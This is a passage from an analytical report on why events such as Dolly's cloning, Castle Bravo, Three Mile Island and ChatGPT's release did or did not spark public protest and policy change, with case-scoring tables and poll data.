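| May 2026 | Whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or morally wrong | 86% wrong, 9% acceptable |

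The 1993 poll had only 500 respondents, but the jump to 1997 is far too big to be sampling error. Opinion has barely changed since then. Gallup has asked its moral question nearly every year since 2001, and the "morally wrong" share has stayed between 81% and 90%. Griffin had expected attitudes to soften, as they had towards test-tube babies, and Americans did become more liberal on many other moral issues over the same period. One likely reason cloning was different is that parents took test-tube babies home, but nobody has ever met a cloned baby.

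Support for research cloning fell 20 points in six months once the poll question included the word "embryos". It's hard to believe that many people changed their minds so fast. Most had probably never thought about the subject, so either side could commission a poll that appeared to show the country agreed with it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Detailed Survey Results* lists April 2002 polls for Stop Human Cloning, Americans to Ban Cloning and the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, which represented patient groups and universities.

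### Why so little protest, and no federal law

Dolly and Seed had different strengths as triggers for mobilization.

| Feature | Dolly, February 1997 | Seed, January 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | High. The story went round the world in two days | High |
| Visibility to non-experts | High. Anyone could look at the sheep, though only DNA tests proved what she was | None. He had nothing to show |
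| Personal stake | Low | Low |
| Clear attribution | High | High |
| An identifiable opponent | Weak. Wilmut also wanted human cloning prohibited | Strong, but he was one man without a laboratory |
| Prior organization | High among anti-abortion groups, churches and the biotechnology industry, though not around cloning | The same groups, now prepared |
| A ready remedy | Moderate. Clinton could extend existing funding limits | High. Several bills were waiting |
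| Division among experts | Low on cloning a child, high on embryos | The same |

The best explanation for the absence of street protests is that no particular person stood to lose anything from cloning. Fear was widespread and should have helped produce moral shock, but there was no clinic to picket, and nobody knew anyone who was pregnant with a clone. The people with the most direct interest may even have favoured cloning. *Scientist Announces He'll Clone Humans!* (Nichols, 1998) describes the Clone Rights United Front, which the gay-rights veteran Randolfe Wicker founded after Dolly to defend cloning.

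Agreement among elites also mattered, because protesters normally need someone in power to oppose. Clinton had acted before most people had formed an opinion, and the scientist responsible agreed with the critics. But if elite agreement explains the lack of protest, it should also have produced a law. California Healthline's *Anti-Cloning Bill* noted that by 1998 both parties said they wanted to ban human cloning, yet the legislation still failed.

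The dispute over embryos stopped the law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that the biotechnology industry and medical researchers backed the Democratic bill in 1998, that anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives backed the Republican one, and that no other constituency lobbied visibly. The Center campaigns against reproductive cloning and so had reasons to resent both camps, but the votes fit its account. Each camp preferred no law to the other's bill. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the industry opposed human cloning but wanted no legislation, because it considered the funding ban enough. The nine in ten Americans who disapproved of human cloning had no lobby of their own to press for a ban on reproductive cloning, which nobody disputed.

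Britain's Parliament had settled the rules for embryo research in 1990. In 2001 it banned the cloning of babies within days of a court ruling that exposed a gap in the law, but research on cloned embryos stayed legal. American legislators had never agreed on such rules, so every cloning bill reopened the debate over embryos.

Congress was also never forced to act by the birth of a human clone. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos drew headlines by promising clones. The Raëlians, a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. The first monkeys cloned by Dolly's technique were not born until late 2017, and they were cloned from fetal rather than adult cells. The absence of a human clone helps explain why Congress could leave the matter alone for so long, but it can't explain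 the quiet of 1997 and 1998, when nobody knew how hard human cloning would be. As late as February 2001, 45% of Americans expected it to be possible within ten years.

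## Comparing many events, including those that passed quietly

Historians have written a great deal about Sputnik, gene splicing and Dolly because people reacted to them. These three cases can show how a reaction unfolds, but not what caused it. All three appeared on front pages, for example, but so did discoveries that drew no such reaction, and those have to be counted too before front-page coverage can be called a cause. Statisticians call the mistake of studying only the events that drew a reaction "selecting on the outcome".

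Collections of precedents for AI have the same problem. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, chose its historical cases partly because people who work on AI governance often mention them. It also chose cases that differed in how much governments cooperated afterwards, which helps, but its list could not have included an event that everybody has forgotten.

Adding quiet events corrects some of this bias but can't remove all of it, because someone still has to remember those events, usually the experts who worried about them at the time.

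### Events that brought people out

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that the planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands, and the Americans evacuated 236 islanders. The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year.

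The secret came out on 14 March, when a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, reached its home port with 23 contaminated men aboard. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area during the test. Inspectors then found radioactive tuna, and in September one of the crew died. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the history-of-science magazine Distillations that the test made people realize they could be exposed to contamination "through our food, our water, and our air".

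That May, housewives in Tokyo's Suginami ward started a petition against hydrogen bombs. Wittner's *How Japan Learned About* (2012) reports that 32 million people, about a third of the population, had signed by 1955. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* gives 20 million by the end of that year. Even the lower figure is more than a fifth of Japan's population, and far beyond anything that followed Sputnik or Dolly.

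The sources disagree about how much organization existed before the test. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the petitioners as ordinary people who belonged to no movement, though some of the housewives had been meeting for months in a community centre to read about the causes of war. *The Power of Protest* describes a campaign against the bomb that had been growing slowly despite American censorship. Both are probably right, and a small network grew enormously because the test gave its members a reason to go door to door.

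Sick fishermen and fear of contaminated tuna, not the bomb's power, explain the petition. In November 1952 the United States had exploded a hydrogen device of about ten megatons in the same islands, and there was no comparable reaction in Japan. Governments moved much more slowly than the public. India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, but the American military chiefs rejected the idea, and the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere did not come until 1963.

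The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up. The Option Space reports that about 140,000 people left the area, although the plant had released very little radiation. Officials contradicted one another, and investigators later found safety violations.

Protest came quickly because people were ready to organize it. The Harvard Crimson reported that 2,500 people attended a Boston rally that the Clamshell Alliance, an existing anti-nuclear group, had planned only two days earlier. In early May, between 65,000 and 100,000 people gathered in Washington, according to Michigan Daily's *Carter backs nukes for now* (1979). White House Historical Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* gives 65,000 and calls it the largest rally against nuclear energy ever held in the capital.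 peacebuttons.info's *This Week in History* (2013) puts a September rally in New York at 200,000. Bruce Springsteen and other stars had played benefit concerts for the cause that week, which surely increased attendance.

The role of organization is less clear closer to the plant. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes Walsh's view that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available". But when Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists in four communities around Three Mile Island, recruits in two of them were less likely to have come through established social networks. A nearby accident can evidently lead some people to join without being recruited through friends or clubs.

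The dispute over Arpad Pusztai's potatoes is unusual because the demonstration may have been worthless. On 10 August 1998 Pusztai, who worked at the Rowett Institute, a nutrition laboratory in Aberdeen, said on British television that genetically modified (GM) potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats, and that he wouldn't eat them. The institute suspended him two days later. Its audit cleared him of fraud but found that his data did not support his claims. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it badly flawed.

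Pusztai had voiced the same concern on the BBC's *Newsnight* in January 1998, but it drew little attention, according to the timeline in *The strange case of the rats* (Arthur, 1999). The August broadcast made headlines that faded within weeks. Then, on 12 February 1999, the *Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists supporting him. GM food was the lead story in the British press and broadcast news for the next eight to ten days, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament (Durant and Lindsey, 2000).

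One scientist's claim, based on the same rat experiments throughout, got three very different receptions in 13 months. By February the story included a suppressed scientist and an alleged cover-up, the leader of the opposition had raised GM food in Parliament, and several newspapers were running campaigns. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology classed the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Independent on Sunday* as openly campaigning papers and *The Times* as a non-campaigning one.

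British shoppers had bought cheese made with a GM enzyme since the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996. Durant and Lindsey date the public's turn against the technology to March 1996, when the health minister announced that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably given people a fatal brain disease. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it made people distrust official assurances about food.

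Campaigners got supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and national bans led to a near-halt in European approvals, according to AI Impacts. Activists in Britain also tore up trial crops. Yet Mitchell (1999) reported in *Safety of genetically modified food questioned* that a House of Commons committee had examined the subject and seen no evidence that a moratorium was needed.

### Demonstrations that stayed among experts

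On 20 May 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a bacterium controlled by a genome made from chemicals. Working from a computer file, the researchers had made a copy of one species' genome, about a million DNA letters long, in pieces. They joined the pieces in yeast and transplanted the complete genome into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided using the new genome.

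Venter's announcement drew no crowds, then or later, though its theme seemed ideal for triggering mass mobilization. Newspapers discussed whether he had created life, and the ETC Group, which had campaigned against synthetic biology for years, called for a moratorium. On the day of the announcement, President Obama asked his bioethics commission for a report. In December the commission advised against a moratorium and recommended only careful monitoring. A Hart Research poll that autumn found that only about a quarter of American adults had heard a lot or some about synthetic biology. In 2012 more than a hundred organizations signed a call for stricter oversight.

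The influenza experiments of 2011 were more frightening. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December, an American biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

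Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, but it ended up lasting a year. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers came out in full. The American government introduced a review policy for such experiments the same month. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for some of these experiments.

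This sequence closely resembles the early history of recombinant DNA, with a voluntary pause, a dispute among specialists and new rules from the funder. It had no hearings like those in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin already existed, so no city council had to vote on building them, and most of the argument was about whether to publish a paper.

### AlphaGo and its two audiences

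In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go. The game has so many possible positions that many specialists had expected machines to need another decade to beat a top player.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, estimated that more than 280 million Chinese people watched the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat the leading Chinese player, Ke Jie, in a match that Chinese authorities barred from live broadcast. Two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

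Americans and Europeans mostly treated the same result as an interesting science story. Few of them played Go, and the winner was a Western company, so no rival had overtaken them. The White House published reports on AI that autumn, but neither the US nor European governments began anything on the scale of the Chinese plan.

AlphaGo only partly explains the Chinese plan. The Chinese government had already named AI as a priority in 2015, and it published a three-year AI programme in May 2016, too soon after the match for officials to have started from nothing. South Korea provides clearer evidence that the match affected policy. Two days after the last game, its government promised about a trillion won (roughly $860 million at the time) for AI research over five years. The timing was not a coincidence, although some of that money was probably in earlier budgets too.

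Nobody marched in China or the West. The Chinese audience was huge, but the people who acted were officials and investors. The main difference between the two was who had lost, which suggests that features such as "an identifiable opponent" depend on the audience as well as the event.

### Scoring ten cases

The table scores ten cases on the eight features drawn from theories of protest and policymaking, and on the five levels of reaction. Y means yes, N means no, and a question mark means a reasonable person could score it the other way. The scores for Castle Bravo refer to Japan. Gene splicing is scored from the 1973 conference where scientists first discussed it, and Pusztai's claim from February 1999.

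| | Sputnik | Gene splicing | Dolly | Castle Bravo | Three Mile Island | Pusztai | Synthetic cell | H5N1 | AlphaGo, China | AlphaGo, West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | N? | Y | N? | Y | Y |
| Visibility to non-experts | Y | N | Y | Y | Y? | N | N | N | Y | Y? |
| Personal stake | Y? | N | N | Y | Y | Y | N | Y? | N? | N |
| Clear attribution | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y |
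| Identifiable opponent | Y | N | N? | Y | Y | Y | Y? | Y? | Y? | N |
| Prior organization | Y? | N | Y? | Y? | Y | Y | Y | Y? | Y? | N? |
| Ready remedy | Y | N | Y? | Y | Y? | Y | Y? | Y | Y? | N |
| Division among experts | Y | N | N? | Y? | Y | Y | Y? | Y | N | N? |
| **Reaction:** attention | Y | Y? | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Opinion | Y? | N? | Y | Y? | Y | Y? | N? | N? | N? | N? |
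| Salience | Y? | N? | N? | Y? | Y? | Y? | N? | N? | N? | N? |
| Collective action | N | N? | N | Y | Y | Y? | N | N | N | N |
| Policy | Y | Y | Y? | Y? | Y? | Y? | N | Y | Y? | N? |

The salience row is the least reliable. Its scores are guesses based on how newspapers and politicians treated each event, because the polls needed to measure salience mostly don't exist. The policy row is also uncertain, because governments often changed course after an event for reasons that predated it.

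Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁸, or 256, ways. The ten cases here cover only eight of those combinations, because Sputnik, Castle Bravo and Three Mile Island each score yes on all eight features. The other 248 combinations have no cases.

Castle Bravo, Three Mile Island and Sputnik have identical columns, but only the first two brought out crowds. If the scores are right, no formula that uses only these eight answers can predict collective action. One likely reason is that yes-or-no answers are too crude. A Japanese family wondering whether to eat its tuna had a more pressing stake than an American family that heard beeps on the radio. Another likely reason is that a race response like the one to Sputnik depends little on crowds.

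To isolate the effect of one feature, a researcher needs two cases that match on the other seven. Ten cases make 45 pairs, and only two of them qualify. One is Pusztai's claim and H5N1, which differ only on attribution. The scores don't capture that the food was already in people's kitchens while the virus was locked in a laboratory. That is a much more plausible explanation for the different outcomes than people being more likely to mobilize when the cause is in dispute.

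The other pair is Dolly and AlphaGo in China, which differ in the table only in whether there was an opponent. Dolly led to calls for limits, and AlphaGo led to a plan to catch up. This fits the idea that a rival turns a reaction into a race, as happened after Sputnik. But the two events also differ in many ways that the table doesn't include.

Ten cases are more useful for casting doubt on a supposed necessary condition, because one event that led to collective action without meeting the condition is enough. Pusztai's claim led to collective action without suddenness, visibility or clear attribution. The doubts about all three conditions therefore depend on this one case, and on counting torn-up crops and consumer pressure as collective action.

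The five other features were present in all three cases with collective action, but some would have been there by luck. Of the 80 feature scores, 56 are yes, or 70%. A feature unrelated to protest that occurred 70% of the time would have a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, chance of appearing in all three cases. Among eight such features, two or three would do so. Because 25 of the 80 scores carry a question mark, the real margin of error is even larger.

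Of the eight factors, personal stake best matches where collective action occurred. It is the rarest, present in five of the ten cases, but those five include all three that had collective action. The other two are Sputnik and H5N1, where the stake was distant enough to be doubtful. The link between personal stake and collective action is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ten cases that suggested it can't also confirm it.

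### What larger samples show

To get around the shortage of cases, researchers have studied disasters, which are common enough to count. In Birkland's comparison, Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The accident's effects were intangible, and both sides of the nuclear debate were already entrenched. By this account, organized groups on opposing sides can cancel out much of an event's effect on law, even while they hold large protests.

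Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues noted that earlier studies of whether disasters lead to reform mostly relied on one or a few cases and reached mixed results. Their 2021 paper, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, combined a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards since 1970 with reports from 85 countries on their policies for reducing disaster risk. Each country had rated its own progress on 22 activities, using a scale from 1 to 5.

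The study compared each country's hazards from 2007 to 2011 with that country's long-term average, because a storm that is routine in one place can be extraordinary in another. It then tested whether the country's policy scores rose between that period and 2011 to 2015. Neither the number of events nor their severity, measured by deaths, people affected and economic losses, predicted improvement. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. The result held for rich and poor countries and for different baseline periods.

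Outcomes varied a lot between countries. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their usual level, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, while Japan reported none after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear disaster. A researcher who studied only Chile would conclude that disasters cause reform.

The measure has weaknesses. Governments graded themselves, and a score averaged over 22 activities could easily miss one important new law. The index tracks preparations for natural hazards, so it could also miss large policy changes such as Japan's shutdown of all its reactors after Fukushima. Countries that had done much of the work before 2007 might have had less room to improve, although Nohrstedt and colleagues checked this and found no effect. The study measures policy, not protest, and natural hazards usually have no culprit. It is still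 the best evidence that a worse event doesn't reliably produce a bigger response.

Chernobyl is a comparable test for protest. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), Koopmans and Duyvendak used newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in four countries. If a shocking event were enough to cause protest, all four should have reacted alike.

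Protest surged in West Germany, rose more modestly in Switzerland and barely increased in France. The few rallies in the Netherlands drew only a few dozen people. Official advice differed too. At one bridge over the Rhine, authorities on the German side told children to keep off the grass, while officials on the French side said that lettuces very similar to those on the German side were harmless.

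The Germans already had a campaign running. Less than a month before the explosion, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The main opposition party was against the plant and the government insisted on building it, so protesters had allies and a target. The Dutch movement had largely broken up after a failed campaign in 1981, and the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, so protesters had little left to oppose.

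Differences in radiation dose alone don't explain the differences in protest. France and the Netherlands received less than Germany, but Switzerland was in the same middle group as Germany and protested much less, and a German plant in a lightly affected area drew mass demonstrations. In the first weeks, hardly anybody could tell how much had fallen where. Four countries is a small sample, but comparing their reactions to one event is far better than comparing different events, because the event stays the same while the audience changes.

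Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that the success of anti-nuclear movements shaped public opinion, because people stop regarding something as a problem once they see no chance of changing it. Between 1978 and 1987, opposition to nuclear power weakened in France and Belgium, where governments built even more nuclear capacity than they had planned in 1974. It grew enormously in Denmark and Italy, which ended up with none. This order of events looks doubtful for Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and the plants closed afterwards.

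### Five conditions for international agreements

The Option Space asks a narrower question, which is when a shocking event leads governments to sign an agreement. It compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, and concludes that five conditions make an agreement more likely:

- An established institution can bring governments together and draft a text.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
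- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

Chernobyl fits well. Its fallout crossed borders, the source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had the lawyers and engineers to draft treaties and the trust of both sides in the Cold War. Within five months, governments adopted one treaty on early warning of accidents and another on assistance. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and produced no treaty, but it led the American nuclear industry to set up a body to inspect its own plants. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators worldwide copied that model.

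The ozone case had the longest preparation. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry held off most regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs. By then the United Nations had set up a negotiating forum, and the chemical company DuPont, which had developed substitutes it could sell, had switched to supporting controls.

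AI Impacts also lists the Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, as a result of the ozone hole. It can't have been, since governments adopted it in March and the discovery wasn't published until May. The Option Space overstates what the Montreal negotiators had when it refers to "clear attribution". The general theory that CFCs deplete ozone was strong enough to act on, but scientists still disputed what had caused the hole when governments signed the protocol. The research flights that tied it firmly to CFCs reported their findings two weeks later.

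COVID-19 is a more direct counterexample. Governments still argue over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and the United States and China were hardly aligned. Yet members of the World Health Organization adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement in 2025. A defender of the newsletter's claim would presumably reply that the agreement took more than three years, has no means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. Disputed attribution may well slow or weaken an agreement, but it evidently doesn't prevent one, perhaps because countries can share vaccines without agreeing on where a virus came from.

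Cross-border harm isn't necessary for international agreement either. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed no one, but within a year of its announcement 19 European countries had signed a protocol against cloning people. The Option Space itself mentions the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, which governments negotiated before any major disaster.

It is also unclear whether the conditions would be enough together. After Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan, even though the atomic energy agency was in place and the cause was obvious. Defenders of the list can answer that less harm crossed borders, or that the main treaties already existed. They could also say that political interests weren't aligned, but this condition is almost impossible to test, because the usual evidence that governments' interests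 were aligned is a signed agreement.

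## ChatGPT's release and the reaction, 2022 to 2024

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Anyone with an internet connection could try it at home, which nobody could do with Dolly or AlphaGo. Much of what it could do was already possible with GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in mid-2020. GPT-3 writes by predicting one piece of text after another, and it could draft essays, answer questions and produce simple computer code. In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an opinion article that its editors had pieced together from several GPT-3 drafts. Specialists argued about GPT-3 for months, but few politicians or members of the public took notice.

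### Why ChatGPT and not GPT-3

OpenAI's staff didn't expect the reaction. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, recalls that chief executive Sam Altman introduced ChatGPT as an "early demo". OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn and returned to it only when more specialized alternatives failed to catch on inside the company. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

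Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT. John Schulman said its raw capabilities did not "differ substantially" on standard tests from those of OpenAI's earlier models, but it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike said software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year, and that "we don't know" why ChatGPT spread so fast.

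They were comparing ChatGPT with 2022 models, which were built on two years of improvements to GPT-3, so their remarks don't prove that ChatGPT was no better than the 2020 version. It was certainly better at guessing what a user wanted, because OpenAI had trained it on conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Commenters in the forum discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* thought GPT-3 could already do most of the same things with more "intentional wrangling".

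Free access alone can't explain the excitement over ChatGPT, though it is the most obvious explanation and Axios' *How ChatGPT became the next big thing* (2023) pointed to it within two months of the release. OpenAI had dropped its waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. For the next year, people in many countries could open an account, get some free credit and use the model on the company's website, but there was no comparable excitement.

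A chat format wasn't enough either. In August 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, released a free chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to Americans. Journalists enjoyed its insults about Meta's chief executive, but interest soon faded. Google's LaMDA held much better conversations, and it made headlines that June when an engineer, Blake Lemoine, said it was conscious. But the public couldn't try it, so readers had to take either his word or Google's.

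ChatGPT combined good answers, free access and a chat box. It probably took all three to produce such a large reaction, but there have been too few releases to tell how much each contributed.

The rapid adoption was partly a result of these features, and it drew more attention because the growth was itself a news story. The Option Space gives a figure of 100 million users in two months, which is an estimate by bank analysts, not a count. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, which let users show the demonstration to people who had never opened the site.

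### Attention, and a delayed change of opinion

Press coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Even sixfold could be a bit high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) separately counted headlines about ChatGPT and AI, and found 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023.

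The tone of the coverage also became more alarmed. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from before the release and half from after. One reader judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from stories about fraud and abuse, but vague references to the threat of AI also roughly doubled. The study period ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes two months in which famous scientists were issuing warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language.

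Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI is the best test of opinion. People usually treat the survey of 12 to 18 December 2022, reported in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), as the "before" reading, but ChatGPT was already two weeks old and had passed a million users. The answers were about the same as in November 2021 (figures in Campus Technology's *Pew Research*, 2023). Concern jumped in the next survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, and *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no further change a year later. HR Dive gives Pew's figures for how many adults had used ChatGPT by then.

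| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Had ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | No figure |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% (July 2023) |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% (February 2024) |

Opinion did not visibly change in the first two weeks after the release, but it did over the following eight months. Those months included the releases of Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot and OpenAI's more powerful GPT-4, two public letters about AI risk, and a Hollywood strike. The survey can't separate their effects.

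People's own use of ChatGPT almost certainly does not explain the whole rise in concern. Suppose the 18% who had used it started out as worried as everyone else, so that 62% of them were not yet mostly concerned. If all of those people had changed their minds and nobody else had, the national share who were mostly concerned would have risen by 0.18 × 0.62, or about 11 points, but it rose by 14. Most of the newly concerned probably got their impression from the news or from other people.

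Age patterns also make it unlikely that first-hand use was the main source of fear. About a third of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT by summer 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, and 42% of that age group were mostly concerned about AI. Among people 65 and over, 61% were mostly concerned, though only 10% had used ChatGPT even by early 2025. This doesn't show that using a chatbot reassures people, because the young and the old differ in many other ways.

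Greater awareness can't explain the rise by itself either. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than people who had heard a little. Concern rose by 16 points in the first group and 19 in the second, so the content of what they heard probably changed. The rise also wasn't confined to one party. Republicans were more concerned in 2021, but Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who were concerned rose from 31% to 46% in two years.

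All of this depends heavily on one survey question in one country. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found mixed evidence on how feelings about AI were changing, partly because few good surveys repeated the same questions.

The salience of AI as a national problem barely changed. When Gallup (2023) asked 1,013 Americans in April 2023 to name the country's most important problem, about two gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers and technology. The interviews began within days of worldwide headlines about a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The question can pick up a sudden event, since the share naming guns rose from 1% to 7% in a month, after a gunman killed six people at a Nashville school in late March. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) shows that the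 technology answer never rose above 1% between December 2023 and June 2024.

### Two letters from experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Early signers included Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

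More than 30,000 people eventually signed the open letter calling for a pause, which is a lot for a letter by scientists but very few for a petition. At least 20 million Japanese people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs after the Castle Bravo test. No major laboratory announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These rivals could all sign because the statement committed them to nothing specific. In Kingdon's terms, it helped officials see a problem but gave them no proposal. The pause letter did contain a proposal, but the companies would not adopt it and no government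 was ready to impose it.

The signers of the letters didn't represent the views of their whole profession. When McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences, 47% were more excited than concerned and only 15% were more concerned than excited. The public leaned heavily the other way. The sample was not random, and the question was about AI in daily life rather than extinction, but the gap between the experts and the public is large. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the letters could find plenty of experts who agreed.

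### The Hollywood strikes

The clearest collective action of 2023 that included demands about AI came from film and television writers. The Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 screenwriters, went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, with about 160,000 members, joined on 14 July and stayed out until November. Hollywood's writers and actors had not been on strike together since 1960.

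Writers went on strike in 2023 because they were angry about low payments from streaming services and about studios hiring fewer writers for shorter periods, not because of ChatGPT. Their contract was due to expire on 1 May anyway. AI was a smaller item on the list of demands that members approved in March, but it became more prominent after the studios rejected the guild's AI proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead. Picketers could also explain the danger of a machine writing scripts more easily than streaming residuals, which few outsiders understood.

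The contract that ended the strike included these terms on AI:

- AI can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a human writer's credit or pay.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may do so with the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful.

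These terms protect writers' pay and credits, but they don't ban AI or settle whether companies may train on scripts. Of the writers who voted, 99% approved the contract. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves, but only 78% of those who voted approved their deal, and some critics thought its protections against AI were too weak.

An existing union mattered because it had already solved the problem Olson described, in which everyone waits for somebody else to protest. The guild had dues, a list of members, people to run the picket lines and a legal right to bargain, and the studios couldn't easily make new shows without its members. Illustrators had at least as strong a grievance, since image generators could already imitate their styles. In December 2022 they filled the portfolio site ArtStation with images protesting against AI, and in January 2023 three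 artists sued the makers of image generators. But most illustrators are freelancers, and American competition law generally stops independent contractors from bargaining as a group, so they had no contract to renegotiate and nobody was obliged to meet them.

The guild's history suggests that being organized wasn't enough either. It agreed its previous contract in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and AI was not a major issue. The comparison is imperfect because the guild had drawn up its demands before the announcement and the pandemic had shut down most filming. Still, the guild paid far more attention to AI once its members could ask a chatbot for a script and read the result.

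Scoring the eight features separately for the writers shows how different their position was from the general public's.

| Feature | GPT-3, the public, June 2020 | ChatGPT, the public, November 2022 | ChatGPT, screenwriters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | Low | High | High |
| Visibility to non-experts | Low. Most people could not try it | High | High |
| Personal stake | Low | Moderate. Job losses seemed likely, but mostly for others | High |
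| Clear attribution | High | High | High |
| An identifiable opponent | None | Weak. OpenAI was giving away something useful | Strong. The studios |
| Prior organization | Low | Low | Very high |
| A ready remedy | None | Weak | High. A clause in a contract |
| Division among experts | High | High | High, but the writers' demands did not depend on it |

The score for the public's personal stake reflects a gap in the polls. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but Dreksler and colleagues report that most people in North America and Europe don't expect to lose their own job to it in the next few years. Many people were worried about the economy in general, and that kind of worry rarely leads people to protest.

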